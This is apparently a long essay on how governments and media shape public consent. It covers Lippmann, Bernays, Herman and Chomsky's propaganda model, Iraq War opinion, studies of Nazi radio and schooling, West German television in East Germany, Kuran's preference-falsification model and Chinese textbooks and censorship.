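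In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann argued that citizens judge most public questions from the pictures in their heads, because they cannot observe the events directly. Officials can shape these pictures by choosing which facts to release. During the First World War, for example, Britain, Germany and the United States spread out the news of heavy losses so that civilians would not grasp the total. French soldiers had seen the losses for themselves, and many mutinied in 1917 after another failed offensive. Lippmann thought leaders had the most freedom where the costs of a policy were distant or delayed, as they often are in foreign affairs.

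In *Public Opinion* (1922), Walter Lippmann called the shaping of public opinion by leaders the "manufacture of consent". He wrote that the practice was very old but that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved it. Shrewd leaders also consulted their subordinates, partly "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result". As a remedy, he proposed independent research bodies that would give officials and journalists reliable facts.

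Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political critic, portrays Lippmann as an antidemocrat who wanted experts to manage the public. Jansen replies that Lippmann meant "manufacture of consent" as a criticism. She is right about the phrase, but Chomsky's reading has some basis. Lippmann doubted that ordinary people could form sound opinions on most public questions, and in *The Phantom Public* (1925) he called them a "bewildered herd".

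Edward Bernays, who had worked for Creel's committee, made a business of what Lippmann feared. In *Crystallizing Public Opinion* (1923), he quoted Lippmann on why organisations hire press agents. Jansen shows that he left out the next part, in which Lippmann calls the press agent a "censor and propagandist" who answers only to his employer. In *Propaganda* (1928), Bernays told readers that their minds were shaped largely "by men we have never heard of", and that a large society needed this to run smoothly.

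In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), his fullest defence of his trade, Bernays argued that freedom of speech includes the freedom to persuade, which made that trade "the very essence of the democratic process". He advised readers to study what the public already thought, win over the leaders of clubs, unions and churches, and stage events that newspapers would report as news. He admitted that demagogues could use the same methods, but expected responsible leaders to outmanoeuvre them. He also thought leaders could take people only in a direction they already wanted to go. But when a decision was pressing, he thought a leader often could not wait for the public to understand it, because the average adult had only six years of schooling, a figure well below the 1940 census median of more than eight.

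Competition protects the public only if somebody argues the other side. In the early 1950s Bernays worked for the United Fruit Company. Guatemala's elected government, led by Jacobo Árbenz, had forced the company to sell land there and had redistributed it. According to New Histories, Bernays persuaded American newspapers to portray Árbenz as a serious communist threat. Few of their readers had any other source of news about Guatemala. In 1954 the CIA backed a coup that overthrew Árbenz. It is uncertain how much Bernays contributed, because President Eisenhower's officials had their own fears of communism.

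Bernays also had a commercial reason to exaggerate what he could do, but he concedes in *Propaganda*, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays*, that the masses can be controlled only "within certain limits".

### Five filters

In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky (1988) tried to explain how a press without a censor could still produce propaganda. Their propaganda model describes five "filters" that remove much of the news that would trouble government and business.

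The first filter is ownership. Starting a national weekly in Britain cost less than £1,000 in 1837, but the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even, a sum only the rich could pay. By the 1980s, 24 companies made up the top tier of American media, with median assets of $2.6 billion, and bankers and business executives held many of their board seats.

Advertising favours publications whose readers have money to spend. The *Daily Herald*, a British newspaper that supported the labour movement, closed in 1964. It had 4.7 million readers in its last year, but most were working-class and advertisers would not pay much to reach them.

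Journalists also need a steady supply of news from sources they can quote without much checking. Governments and companies provide it free, and a reporter who offends them may lose access. Herman and Chomsky use the word "flak" for the complaints, lawsuits and threats that follow unwelcome reporting. It takes money or public office to produce flak that can seriously harm an editor. The last filter was anticommunism, which allowed people to dismiss critics of American policy as friends of the enemy. After the Cold War, Herman suggested that faith in free markets had partly taken its place.

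Journalists do not have to lie for this to happen. Herman and Chomsky thought reporters often worked "with complete integrity and goodwill" and believed they were choosing the news objectively. As in Gramsci's account of hegemony, people can uphold a system without anyone ordering them to.

### One priest and a hundred other victims

In October 1984 Polish secret policemen murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who supported the banned trade union Solidarity. Herman and Chomsky compared the coverage of his death with that of a hundred priests, nuns and other religious workers who died violently in Latin America between 1964 and 1985, mostly in countries whose governments had American support. They expected the press to care more about the victim of an enemy state. These are their counts for the *New York Times*:

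| Victims | Articles | Column inches | Front-page articles | Editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popiełuszko, Poland | 78 | 1,183 | 10 | 3 |
| Archbishop Óscar Romero, El Salvador | 16 | 219 | 4 | 0 |
| Four American churchwomen, El Salvador | 26 | 201.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 23 religious victims, Guatemala | 7 | 66.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 other religious victims, Latin America | 8 | 117.5 | 1 | 0 |

The hundred victims received 57 articles between them, or 0.57 each, so the Polish priest received about 137 times as many as the average Latin American victim.

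This ratio overstates the bias. Popiełuszko was famous, and Poland put his killers on trial, which gave reporters weeks of testimony to write about. Many of the Latin American victims were little known outside their own districts. Romero is a fairer comparison, because he was an archbishop and a gunman shot him while he was saying mass. He still received only about a fifth as many articles as Popiełuszko, and no editorial. The lack of a trial explains part of that difference, but the Salvadoran authorities were responsible for that. If reporters depend on governments for news, a friendly government can reduce coverage of a murder by not investigating it.

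### Mistaken beliefs about Iraq

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush's administration said that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and ties to al-Qaeda. The media watchdog FAIR studied two weeks of network evening news that February. Of the 267 American guests in stories about Iraq, 199 were current or former officials, and only one of those officials expressed doubts about the war. FAIR shares much of Herman and Chomsky's outlook, but the *New York Times* had no ideological motive to criticise its own reporting on Iraqi weapons, and it told readers in 2004 that some of that reporting had lacked rigour.

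Many Americans held false beliefs that favoured the Iraq War. In October 2002 two-thirds thought Saddam had helped the terrorists behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public Support* (2023). In the months after the invasion, Steven Kull and colleagues asked people whether the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, whether it had found clear evidence that Saddam worked with al-Qaeda, and whether most of the world supported the war. Some 60 per cent were wrong about at least one. The figure was 80 per cent among people who got most of their news from Fox, and 23 per cent among those who relied on public broadcasting. Only 23 per cent of people with none of the false beliefs supported the war, compared with 86 per cent of those with all three.

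These differences do not show that television created the beliefs. People who already favoured the war may have chosen Fox and accepted whatever seemed to justify an invasion. The timing also suggests that the administration's 2002 campaign for war did more to sustain suspicion of Saddam than to create it. In a poll two days after the attacks of 2001, 78 per cent of Americans already thought he was probably involved. In January 2002, months before the main campaign, Pew found that 73 per cent favoured military action to remove him and 16 per cent opposed it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* also argues that Americans had decided he was dangerous well before 2003. They had been hearing about his crimes since he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many of the reports were true.

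American opinion had generally turned against the Iraq War by 2005, according to Axios' *20 years on, most Americans say Iraq invasion was the wrong decision* (2023), though most Republicans still supported it. In a 2023 poll reported in Air Force Times' *Polls show support for Iraq War drop in 20 years post invasion* (2023), only 36 per cent said the invasion had been right.

Americans learned from the same news organisations that inspectors had found no weapons and that soldiers kept dying. Herman and Chomsky can reply that politicians had begun to disagree about the war, and that the press allows debate when powerful people disagree. This is plausible, but it makes their model harder to disprove, since the model can then explain both an obedient press and a critical one. The change of opinion fits Lippmann's account better, because the war's effects were no longer distant. But by then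 the war had begun, and American troops did not leave until 2011. Axios reports an estimate of 200,000 Iraqi dead.

### What people read and what they believe

Critics object that the propaganda model explains what the media publish, but not what people believe. Studies of elections give them some support. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign, and found that the campaign converted only about 8 per cent of them from one party to the other. In 2006 a candidate for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random where and when to run about $2 million of his advertising. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other campaign contact,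 and estimated an average effect of zero on how people voted in general elections.

But in an election each side answers the other, whereas Herman and Chomsky were mainly concerned with subjects on which leaders agree and opposing views go unheard. In a 2020 experiment closer to this situation, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their opinions changed, but they went back to watching Fox afterward, and most of the changes had faded two months later.

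Herman answered the critics in *The Propaganda Model Revisited*, published in Monthly Review. He said the model describes how the media behave and does not imply that their propaganda always works. He and Chomsky had often pointed to cases where it failed. In surveys from the late 1970s onwards, for example, around 70 per cent of Americans agreed that the Vietnam War was "fundamentally wrong and immoral" and not just a mistake, a view that leading newspapers seldom expressed.

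This reply defends the model but not the book's title, *Manufacturing Consent*, which implies that the public was persuaded. The book opens by saying that the media exist partly to "inculcate individuals with the values, beliefs, and codes of behavior" that fit them into society. A lopsided count of newspaper articles is evidence that somebody tried to do this, or that the system tends towards it, but showing that it succeeded would require evidence about readers.

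### Whether to call it domination

Manufactured consent is arguably a form of domination, because voters can check a government's power only if they know what it is doing. If officials control what voters know until a war has started, the next election comes too late to stop it. That election may also offer little choice. In 2004, Bush's main opponent, John Kerry, had voted to authorise the Iraq War.

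However, Americans could read foreign newspapers, and hundreds of thousands marched in New York a month before the invasion of Iraq. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in 2006 and elected Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start, in 2008. If all successful one-sided persuasion counted as domination, most election campaigns would too. Herman and Chomsky wrote of "elite domination of the media", which is a narrower claim than domination of the public.

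The second argument is stronger for American voters in 2003. The government misled them about a major decision, but they could still punish it and eventually did. The word "domination" fits Iraqis under the occupation much better, though nobody had sought their consent. It also fits Americans in 1918, who faced the draft and could go to prison for urging others to resist it. Debs ran for president from his cell in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes. Wilson refused to release him, and he stayed in prison until President Warren Harding commuted his sentence at Christmas 1921, three years after the fighting ended.

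## Germany under two dictatorships

In 1933, Germans lost the power to vote out their leaders when Adolf Hitler's government banned every party except his own. His dictatorship lasted until 1945. In 1949, communists backed by the Soviet Union founded the German Democratic Republic in the east of the country, and they held no free national election until they had lost control of the new state. Both governments ran the schools, the radio and a secret police force. In both periods, distance and terrain kept some Germans from receiving broadcasts that reached others, so researchers can estimate the broadcasts' effects.

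### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio stations mostly avoided politics until 1929. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, then used radio to argue against extremists and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler took control of radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. During the five-week campaign for the 5 March election, he spoke on the radio 16 times and allowed only his own party and its coalition partner on air.

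Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used transmitter power, distance and terrain to calculate how well people in more than 900 districts could receive radio broadcasts. The Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better between the elections of 1928 and 1930, but faster there between November 1932 and March 1933. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. On these figures, five weeks of Nazi broadcasting produced about a quarter of the party's gain since November.

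Engineers had placed the transmitters to reach as many listeners as possible, so districts with good reception were not typical. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, occupations, earlier voting and distance from large cities. They found that reception had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio became political. Lasting differences between districts are therefore unlikely to explain why the effect changed direction when the broadcasts did.

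In 1933, Germans may have learned from radio broadcasts who was winning without changing their minds. The police had already arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis had attacked Social Democratic meetings. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 58 per cent of the people who joined the Nazi Party between February and May, but many Germans joined that spring to protect their jobs.

Elections after March 1933 are worthless as evidence of public opinion, so Adena and colleagues studied how Germans treated their Jewish neighbours. They counted letters to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic newspaper, and Jews deported from each town up to 1942, a period when many deportations still began with a denunciation by a local person. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, roughly the difference between typical and good reception, there were 21 per cent more deportations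 and 22 per cent more letters.

These averages combine opposite effects in different towns. In German towns that had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death of the fourteenth century, the effect of radio was about three times the average. In towns that had a Jewish community then but no massacre, the same improvement in reception reduced deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent. Adena and colleagues argue that if the broadcasts had only signalled that nobody would punish attacks on Jews, they would not have reduced hostility anywhere. They conclude that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, and that in tolerant towns they turned listeners against the regime. The argument is persuasive if the events of 1349 are a reasonable guide to attitudes in the 1930s.

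### What Nazi schooling left behind

Nazi teachers worked racial doctrine into the whole curriculum, and the official handbook for instructing the Hitler Youth devoted 45 of its 105 pages to it. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines whether this had a lasting effect, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered about 5,300 people in 264 towns. It counts people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about whether Jews had too much influence, whether they were partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploited their status as victims.

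About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, but about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s did. After allowing for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6 per cent. The difference in average opinion was smaller. On a scale from 1 to 7 based on all seven questions about Jews, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than others, who averaged 3.15.

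People born in the 1920s spent longer under Nazi teaching and were more antisemitic than average, but the men among them were no more likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, whose units suffered very heavy losses. Fewer men of that age survived in places with a record of antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

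Towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members showed no additional rise in antisemitism among people who grew up under Hitler. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute the rise mainly to schools and youth organisations. They reached this conclusion by elimination, because almost every child went to school, leaving no untaught group for comparison. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, and those born in 1939 were only about six when the war ended. But hardship alone would not explain why the rise was larger in places that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Children there probably heard the same ideas at home as in class.

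Both studies provide good evidence that a dictatorship can spread hatred of a minority, but this does not show that people accepted their own subjection. Someone who learned at school to despise Jews could still resent having no vote and no free press. A man who denounced his Jewish neighbour used the dictatorship's power against somebody else, and we cannot tell from this how he felt about its power over him. The people the Nazis dominated most completely appear in these figures only as victims.

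### Terror and consent

Historians disagree about why most Germans did not resist Hitler. After the war, many Germans said they had lived in terror of the Gestapo, the secret police. Robert Gellately challenged this account in *Backing Hitler* (2001). The Gestapo was small. In 1937 it had about 300 staff for some four million people in the Düsseldorf region. Gellately found that most of its cases against Jews began with denunciations by ordinary people. Newspapers also reported openly on the concentration camps, and Gellately argues that many readers approved of locking up Communists, criminals and others they disliked.

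Richard Evans, another historian of Nazi Germany, objects that this account neglects how the dictatorship began. In 1933 the police and Nazi stormtroopers imprisoned perhaps 100,000 people and killed hundreds. Most of the victims were Communists and Social Democrats, whose parties had won about 13 million votes the previous November. A small Gestapo was enough later because the people most able to organise resistance were in prison, in exile or dead. Denunciations are also ambiguous, since many people used the Gestapo to settle a quarrel with a neighbour or spouse.

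Public displays of support are very poor evidence of real support. In a November 1933 referendum, 2,154 of the 2,242 inmates who voted at the Dachau concentration camp backed the government that had imprisoned them.

Postwar surveys are more informative because respondents no longer had to fear the Gestapo. American occupation officials repeatedly asked Germans in their zone whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. Between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent called it a good idea badly carried out, although they had reason to tell the Americans the opposite. Some may have been thinking of jobs, since unemployment had fallen from six million in early 1933 to under a million by the late 1930s. In Hume's terms, they could have had an opinion of interest without believing that Hitler was entitled to rule them.

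The evidence of Nazi terror and the evidence of popular consent largely concern different people. The Nazis used terror mainly against those who already opposed them, and they had considerable support among the rest. But after 1933, someone who might have changed sides no longer had an opposition party to join or an opposition newspaper to read, so even willing support was not a free choice.

### Western television in East Germany

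More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After that, anyone who tried to leave without permission risked prison or death. East Germans could still watch West German television, and by the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of them regularly did. Scholars and politicians generally assumed that this weakened communism, because viewers could see how well West Germans lived and hear news that their own government suppressed. East German officials once feared the same thing, and in the 1960s their youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west.

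Hills and distance blocked the West German television signal in most of the Dresden district, in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this as a natural experiment in *Opium for the Masses*. Their data came from a state institute for youth research, which surveyed 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, between November 1988 and February 1989. Its staff handed out unmarked questionnaires in classrooms and workplaces and collected them in a sealed urn, so that respondents could see nobody would trace their answers.

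The government seemed to have solid support. Some 64 per cent of respondents said they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, 78 per cent felt closely attached to East Germany, and 65 per cent said that the use of political power matched their own views. But most of those who agreed chose "largely agree", and only 16 per cent fully agreed with the statement about Marxism-Leninism.

Kern and Hainmueller compared places rather than viewers and non-viewers, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch West German television. About 98 per cent of respondents in the other seven districts watched it at least occasionally, but only about a third did in Dresden, a difference of roughly 66 percentage points. If support was 0.1 points lower in Dresden on a four-point scale, watching raised it by 0.1 divided by 0.66, or 0.15 points, among people whose viewing depended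 on where they lived.

After allowing for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television increased support for the East German government by about 0.2 to 0.25 points, or up to a quarter of the step from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". They describe the effect as 11 to 15 per cent of average support, but they seem to have counted "fully disagree" as zero to get this figure. Their own coding counts it as one, which would make the effect 7 to 9 per cent.

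"Opium for the Masses" (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) suggests that Western television made East Germans more satisfied with the communist regime mainly because it entertained them. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people who could watch Western programmes were more satisfied with their leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possibility was that reports of crime and unemployment had put viewers off the West. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

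Applications to emigrate fit the survey. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications for every thousand people, more than twice the average for the eight districts, although applicants could lose their jobs. East Berlin came second, with 11.8, even though almost everyone there could watch Western television, so reception was not the only influence. Stronger evidence comes from within the Dresden district, where counties with no reception averaged 6.0 applications per thousand people between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

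Officials noticed the pattern too. When residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials pleaded with the government to let it stay, reporting that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The local officials had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the country's leaders largely legalised private dishes in August 1988.

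The study depends heavily on Dresden being otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Its living conditions and votes in 1946, before television arrived, were close to those of the other districts, and East Germans moved house so rarely that few could have left in search of better reception. In an earlier survey, Kern and Hainmueller found a similar effect when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. Some respondents may have hidden their opinions, but this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden hid theirs less than people elsewhere.

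### The greengrocer's sign

Respondents who endorsed Marxism-Leninism did not necessarily believe in it. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the playwright Václav Havel, from neighbouring Czechoslovakia, imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" Head office sent him the sign with the onions and carrots. He does not particularly care whether the workers unite, and his customers look past the sign to see whether he has tomatoes. He displays it because everyone does and because refusing could cause trouble.

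In effect, the greengrocer is telling his superiors and any informers that he will obey and wants to be left alone. Havel points out that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though it would be more accurate. The official slogan spares him that shame because he can ask what is wrong with workers uniting and avoid admitting to himself why he put it up.

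Thousands of identical signs show everyone what their neighbours are doing and what the authorities expect. The greengrocer and the baker across the street therefore put pressure on each other to behave as if they believed the official lies, whether or not they do. La Boétie described a tyrant who draws his helpers from the people he oppresses, and in Havel's account almost everyone is such a helper.

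If the greengrocer takes down the sign and starts saying what he thinks, he will lose his position as manager and go to work in the warehouse for less pay. He will not get his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him will do so without conviction, because they fear attracting suspicion themselves. Havel thought the authorities had to react because the greengrocer had shown that it was possible to refuse. The police arrested Havel himself in May 1979, and he spent almost four years in prison.

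Havel describes a type and offers no evidence of how many shopkeepers fitted it. He also does not say how many people have to refuse before the others follow.

### Kuran's ten people

In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, Kuran published a model of this problem in *Sparks and prairie fires*. In the model, each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (keep the government) and 1 (replace it), but must back one side in public. Each side rewards its supporters with things like company and approval, and the reward grows with the size of the side. People also dislike misrepresenting their own opinion. Kuran assumes that they ignore their effect on the outcome, because one person in a large country has almost no influence.

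If *S* is the share of people who openly oppose the government, a person joins them when

F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

Here F is the reward for joining the opposition, f is the reward for backing the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As the opposition grows, the left side of the inequality rises and the right side falls. A person's threshold is the opposition share at which they change sides.

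In the simplest case, each term equals the number inside its brackets, and the rule reduces to *S* > 1 − *x*. A woman whose *x* is 0.8 will join once more than 20 per cent of people have joined. If opponents also face a punishment of 0.4 on the same scale, her threshold rises to 40 per cent, although she dislikes the government as much as before.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the model to Eastern Europe with an example of ten people, each of whom joins the opposition as soon as it reaches a certain percentage of the group. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. The next two people would join at 20 per cent, so they stay quiet, and so do the other seven.

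Now suppose the second person has a bad encounter with an official and her threshold falls from 20 to 10, while everyone else's stays the same.

| Person | Threshold (%) | Opposition they see (%) | Opposition after their choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
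| 9 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The second person now joins the first, which brings the opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings it to 30 per cent, and so on until only the tenth person still supports the government. Because one person became slightly braver, open opposition has grown from 10 to 90 per cent.

If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same incident would have raised opposition to 20 per cent and no further. An observer could not have told the two groups apart beforehand, because each had one open opponent and nine apparently loyal citizens. Even widespread hatred of a government is not enough to produce open opposition. If all ten people had a threshold of 10, any one of them could bring out the others, but nobody would go first.

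The model explains why a government can look secure shortly before it falls. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. But the model is better at explaining why people fail to foresee revolutions than at predicting them, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and anyone can choose a set afterwards that fits what happened.

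It may also be wrong about why people join. Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) considers ten people who can bring down a government if at least three of them act. Each weighs the cost of joining against the chance of making the difference. Their expectations of one another are consistent in three cases: if nobody joins, if each has about a 4 per cent chance of joining, or if each has about a 28 per cent chance. The same people with the same wishes can therefore be quiet or rebellious, depending on what they expect of each other. Lohmann admits that crowds of hundreds of thousands are harder to explain this way.

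### The autumn of 1989

East Germans had good reason to be afraid. About half a million of them joined a revolt in June 1953, and Soviet tanks crushed it. According to Lohmann, there were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. By 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of some 16 million and had well over 150,000 informers. Roughly 340,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in the country. Soviet forces had also put down reform movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

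Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, removed much of this threat. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and the following summer he let a non-communist government take office in Poland. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left for the West. Those who stayed had seen Poland and Hungary, also Soviet allies, defy the old rules without a Soviet invasion.

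In Leipzig, several thousand people marched after prayers for peace on Monday 25 September. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, although the authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen and many people expected a massacre. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The order to attack never came, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. More than 300,000 people marched on 6 November. Three days later a government spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross the border at once, and guards in Berlin opened the gates to the crowds that gathered.

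These events resemble the chain reaction in Kuran's example. The important difference is that Gorbachev's policy lowered the risk for almost everyone at once. The protests also grew because the intermediaries through whom the party governed did not shoot. Some sympathised with the marchers, and others could no longer count on Soviet help if they started a fight they could not win. In his 1991 article, Kuran suggests that speed mattered too, since with more time Soviet conservatives might have ousted Gorbachev and sent in the army.

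Gorbachev's refusal better explains why the protests could succeed than why particular people joined them. An eyewitness to the crowds wrote years later in The New York Review of Books that historians had discovered a great deal about the diplomacy of 1989 but little new about what moved the demonstrators. Western television does not seem to have been decisive. Almost everyone in Leipzig, the city that led the revolution, could watch it, but Kern found in a 2011 article that access to it made no difference to how fast protest spread from place to place.

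### Belief, habit or concealment

The collapse does not prove that the 64 per cent who professed Marxism-Leninism the previous winter were lying. More than a third of respondents had rejected the statement, so disagreeing cannot have seemed very dangerous. But a state institute asked the questions, often in a classroom, and people who depended on the state for a university place or a job had learned to be careful. Some of the 48 per cent who "largely" agreed were probably giving the answer they had given at school for years, much as the greengrocer put up his sign.

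Habit and concealment can also turn into belief. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, which summarises Kuran's later work, explains that people who never hear an idea in public may eventually stop thinking of it in private. East Germans were less isolated than this, because most could hear West German politicians every evening.

The television study suggests that some support also came from ordinary contentment. Young people may have viewed the government more favourably because West German television made their evenings at home more enjoyable. The entertainment they watched did not argue for communism, and people in Dresden had as much reason to fear the Stasi as people elsewhere. Support based on contentment can be sincere but weak, and it may not last once something better appears.

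Some East Germans believed in socialism but not in the men who ran it. When researchers asked East Germans in late November 1989, after the Wall had opened, what path their country should take, some 86 per cent chose a better, reformed socialism and 5 per cent chose capitalism. By early February, support for reformed socialism had fallen to 56 per cent. Fear can hardly explain the first result, since criticising the government had become safe. The rapid fall suggests that many people changed their minds once they had visited the West, learned how badly their own economy was doing and saw unification as a real possibility. Kuran's basic model leaves out this change because it holds private wishes constant.

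In March 1990 the former ruling party, under a new name, won 16 per cent of the vote in East Germany's first free national election. A year earlier, the same share of young people had fully endorsed Marxism-Leninism. Both figures suggest that firm believers were a small minority, and that many other people's support depended on comfort, routine or the lack of an alternative. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the voters were older and some people had changed their views in the meantime.

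Most East Germans had not known how weak that support was. In early 1990, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year earlier, that there would be a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. People tend to exaggerate how well they foresaw an event, so the true share who had expected it was probably smaller.

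## China under the Communist Party since 1989

The Chinese government fired on its protesters in 1989, unlike the East German government. That spring, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to call for a freer press, action against corruption and talks with the country's leaders. On the night of 3 June the army fought its way to the square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

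The Communist Party kept power in June 1989 by using the army against protesters, but its leaders also thought they had neglected what people believed. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful of them, told army commanders a few days later that the worst mistake of the past decade had been in education, especially political education. In the 1990s the party began a patriotic education campaign, in which schools taught that foreign powers had humiliated China for a century, from the Opium War of 1839 until the party took over in 1949. Xi Jinping, the leader since 2012, promises the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and a law on patriotic education took effect in 2024.

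The party also took credit for making people richer. Output per person rose roughly elevenfold between 1990 and 2019. Like an emperor who claimed the Mandate of Heaven, the party asks people to judge it by the good it does, so a long slump would count against it.

Censorship keeps out much of the contrary evidence. Chinese editors censor themselves or follow orders from the party's Propaganda Department, and social media companies filter and delete posts. Since 2003 the Great Firewall has blocked foreign websites, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*. In 2013 Gary King and colleagues found that social media censors left much criticism alone and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together. In Kuran's terms, the censors were more concerned about people who disliked the government finding one another than about how many such people there were.

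### New textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010 the government replaced the politics textbooks in China's high schools. One of their writers expected the new books to "influence an entire generation of young people". *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they did.

The provinces switched to the new books in several waves between those dates, and only for students just starting high school. Two students from the same province who started a year apart could therefore study different books for three years and take university entrance examinations based on them. If the younger student trusted officials more, the reason might be that younger students everywhere were more trusting. To account for this, Cantoni and colleagues compared the change in trust between students in provinces that switched with the change over the same years in provinces that had not.

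The new books said that the government had authority because it followed the law. They mentioned elections 120 times, compared with twice in the old ones, but taught that political participation was orderly only under the party's leadership. They blamed unrestrained markets for inequality and instability, and compared state-owned companies to the pillars of a skyscraper.

In 2013 nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University answered an online survey. Those who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more than those who had not, and thought bribery less common. They also considered China more democratic, but were warier of unlimited democracy and free markets. On these subjects the textbooks shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentiles. On a typical question, they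 persuaded about 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government.

Other lessons had little effect. Students did not feel significantly more Chinese or closer to ethnic minorities, and their concern for the environment fell slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. They were less likely to own shares or bonds, but no more or less active in politics.

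The students may have learned what to say without believing it, but Cantoni and colleagues avoided questions that resembled examination questions, and the answers varied widely. Students who used the new books were also no more trusting of banks, charities or people in general, so they had not simply become more positive about everything. Only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates replied, but a later survey of 347 who had not replied gave similar results on most subjects, including trust in officials.

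Peking University's students are exceptionally good at learning textbooks, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, so it is hard to say whether the books affected everyone else more or less. The study also compares two sets of official textbooks, so it can't show how much Chinese schooling as a whole affects people's beliefs. Still, it is better evidence of a legitimating belief than the studies of Nazi schooling, because these books improved students' opinion of their rulers, while Nazi teachers made children more hostile to a minority.

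### An uncensored internet that few students used

Censorship in China seems to work partly because many people don't seek out blocked information even when they can get through the Great Firewall. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment that gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the firewall. Nearly half never used them, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

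For the first four months, the researchers also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites and then quizzes with small cash prizes. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that these students' time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost none to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

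By the end, these students knew more about events the censors had hidden, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Their trust in the government was 21 per cent lower than that of students without access, and they rated its political and economic performance more than a point lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

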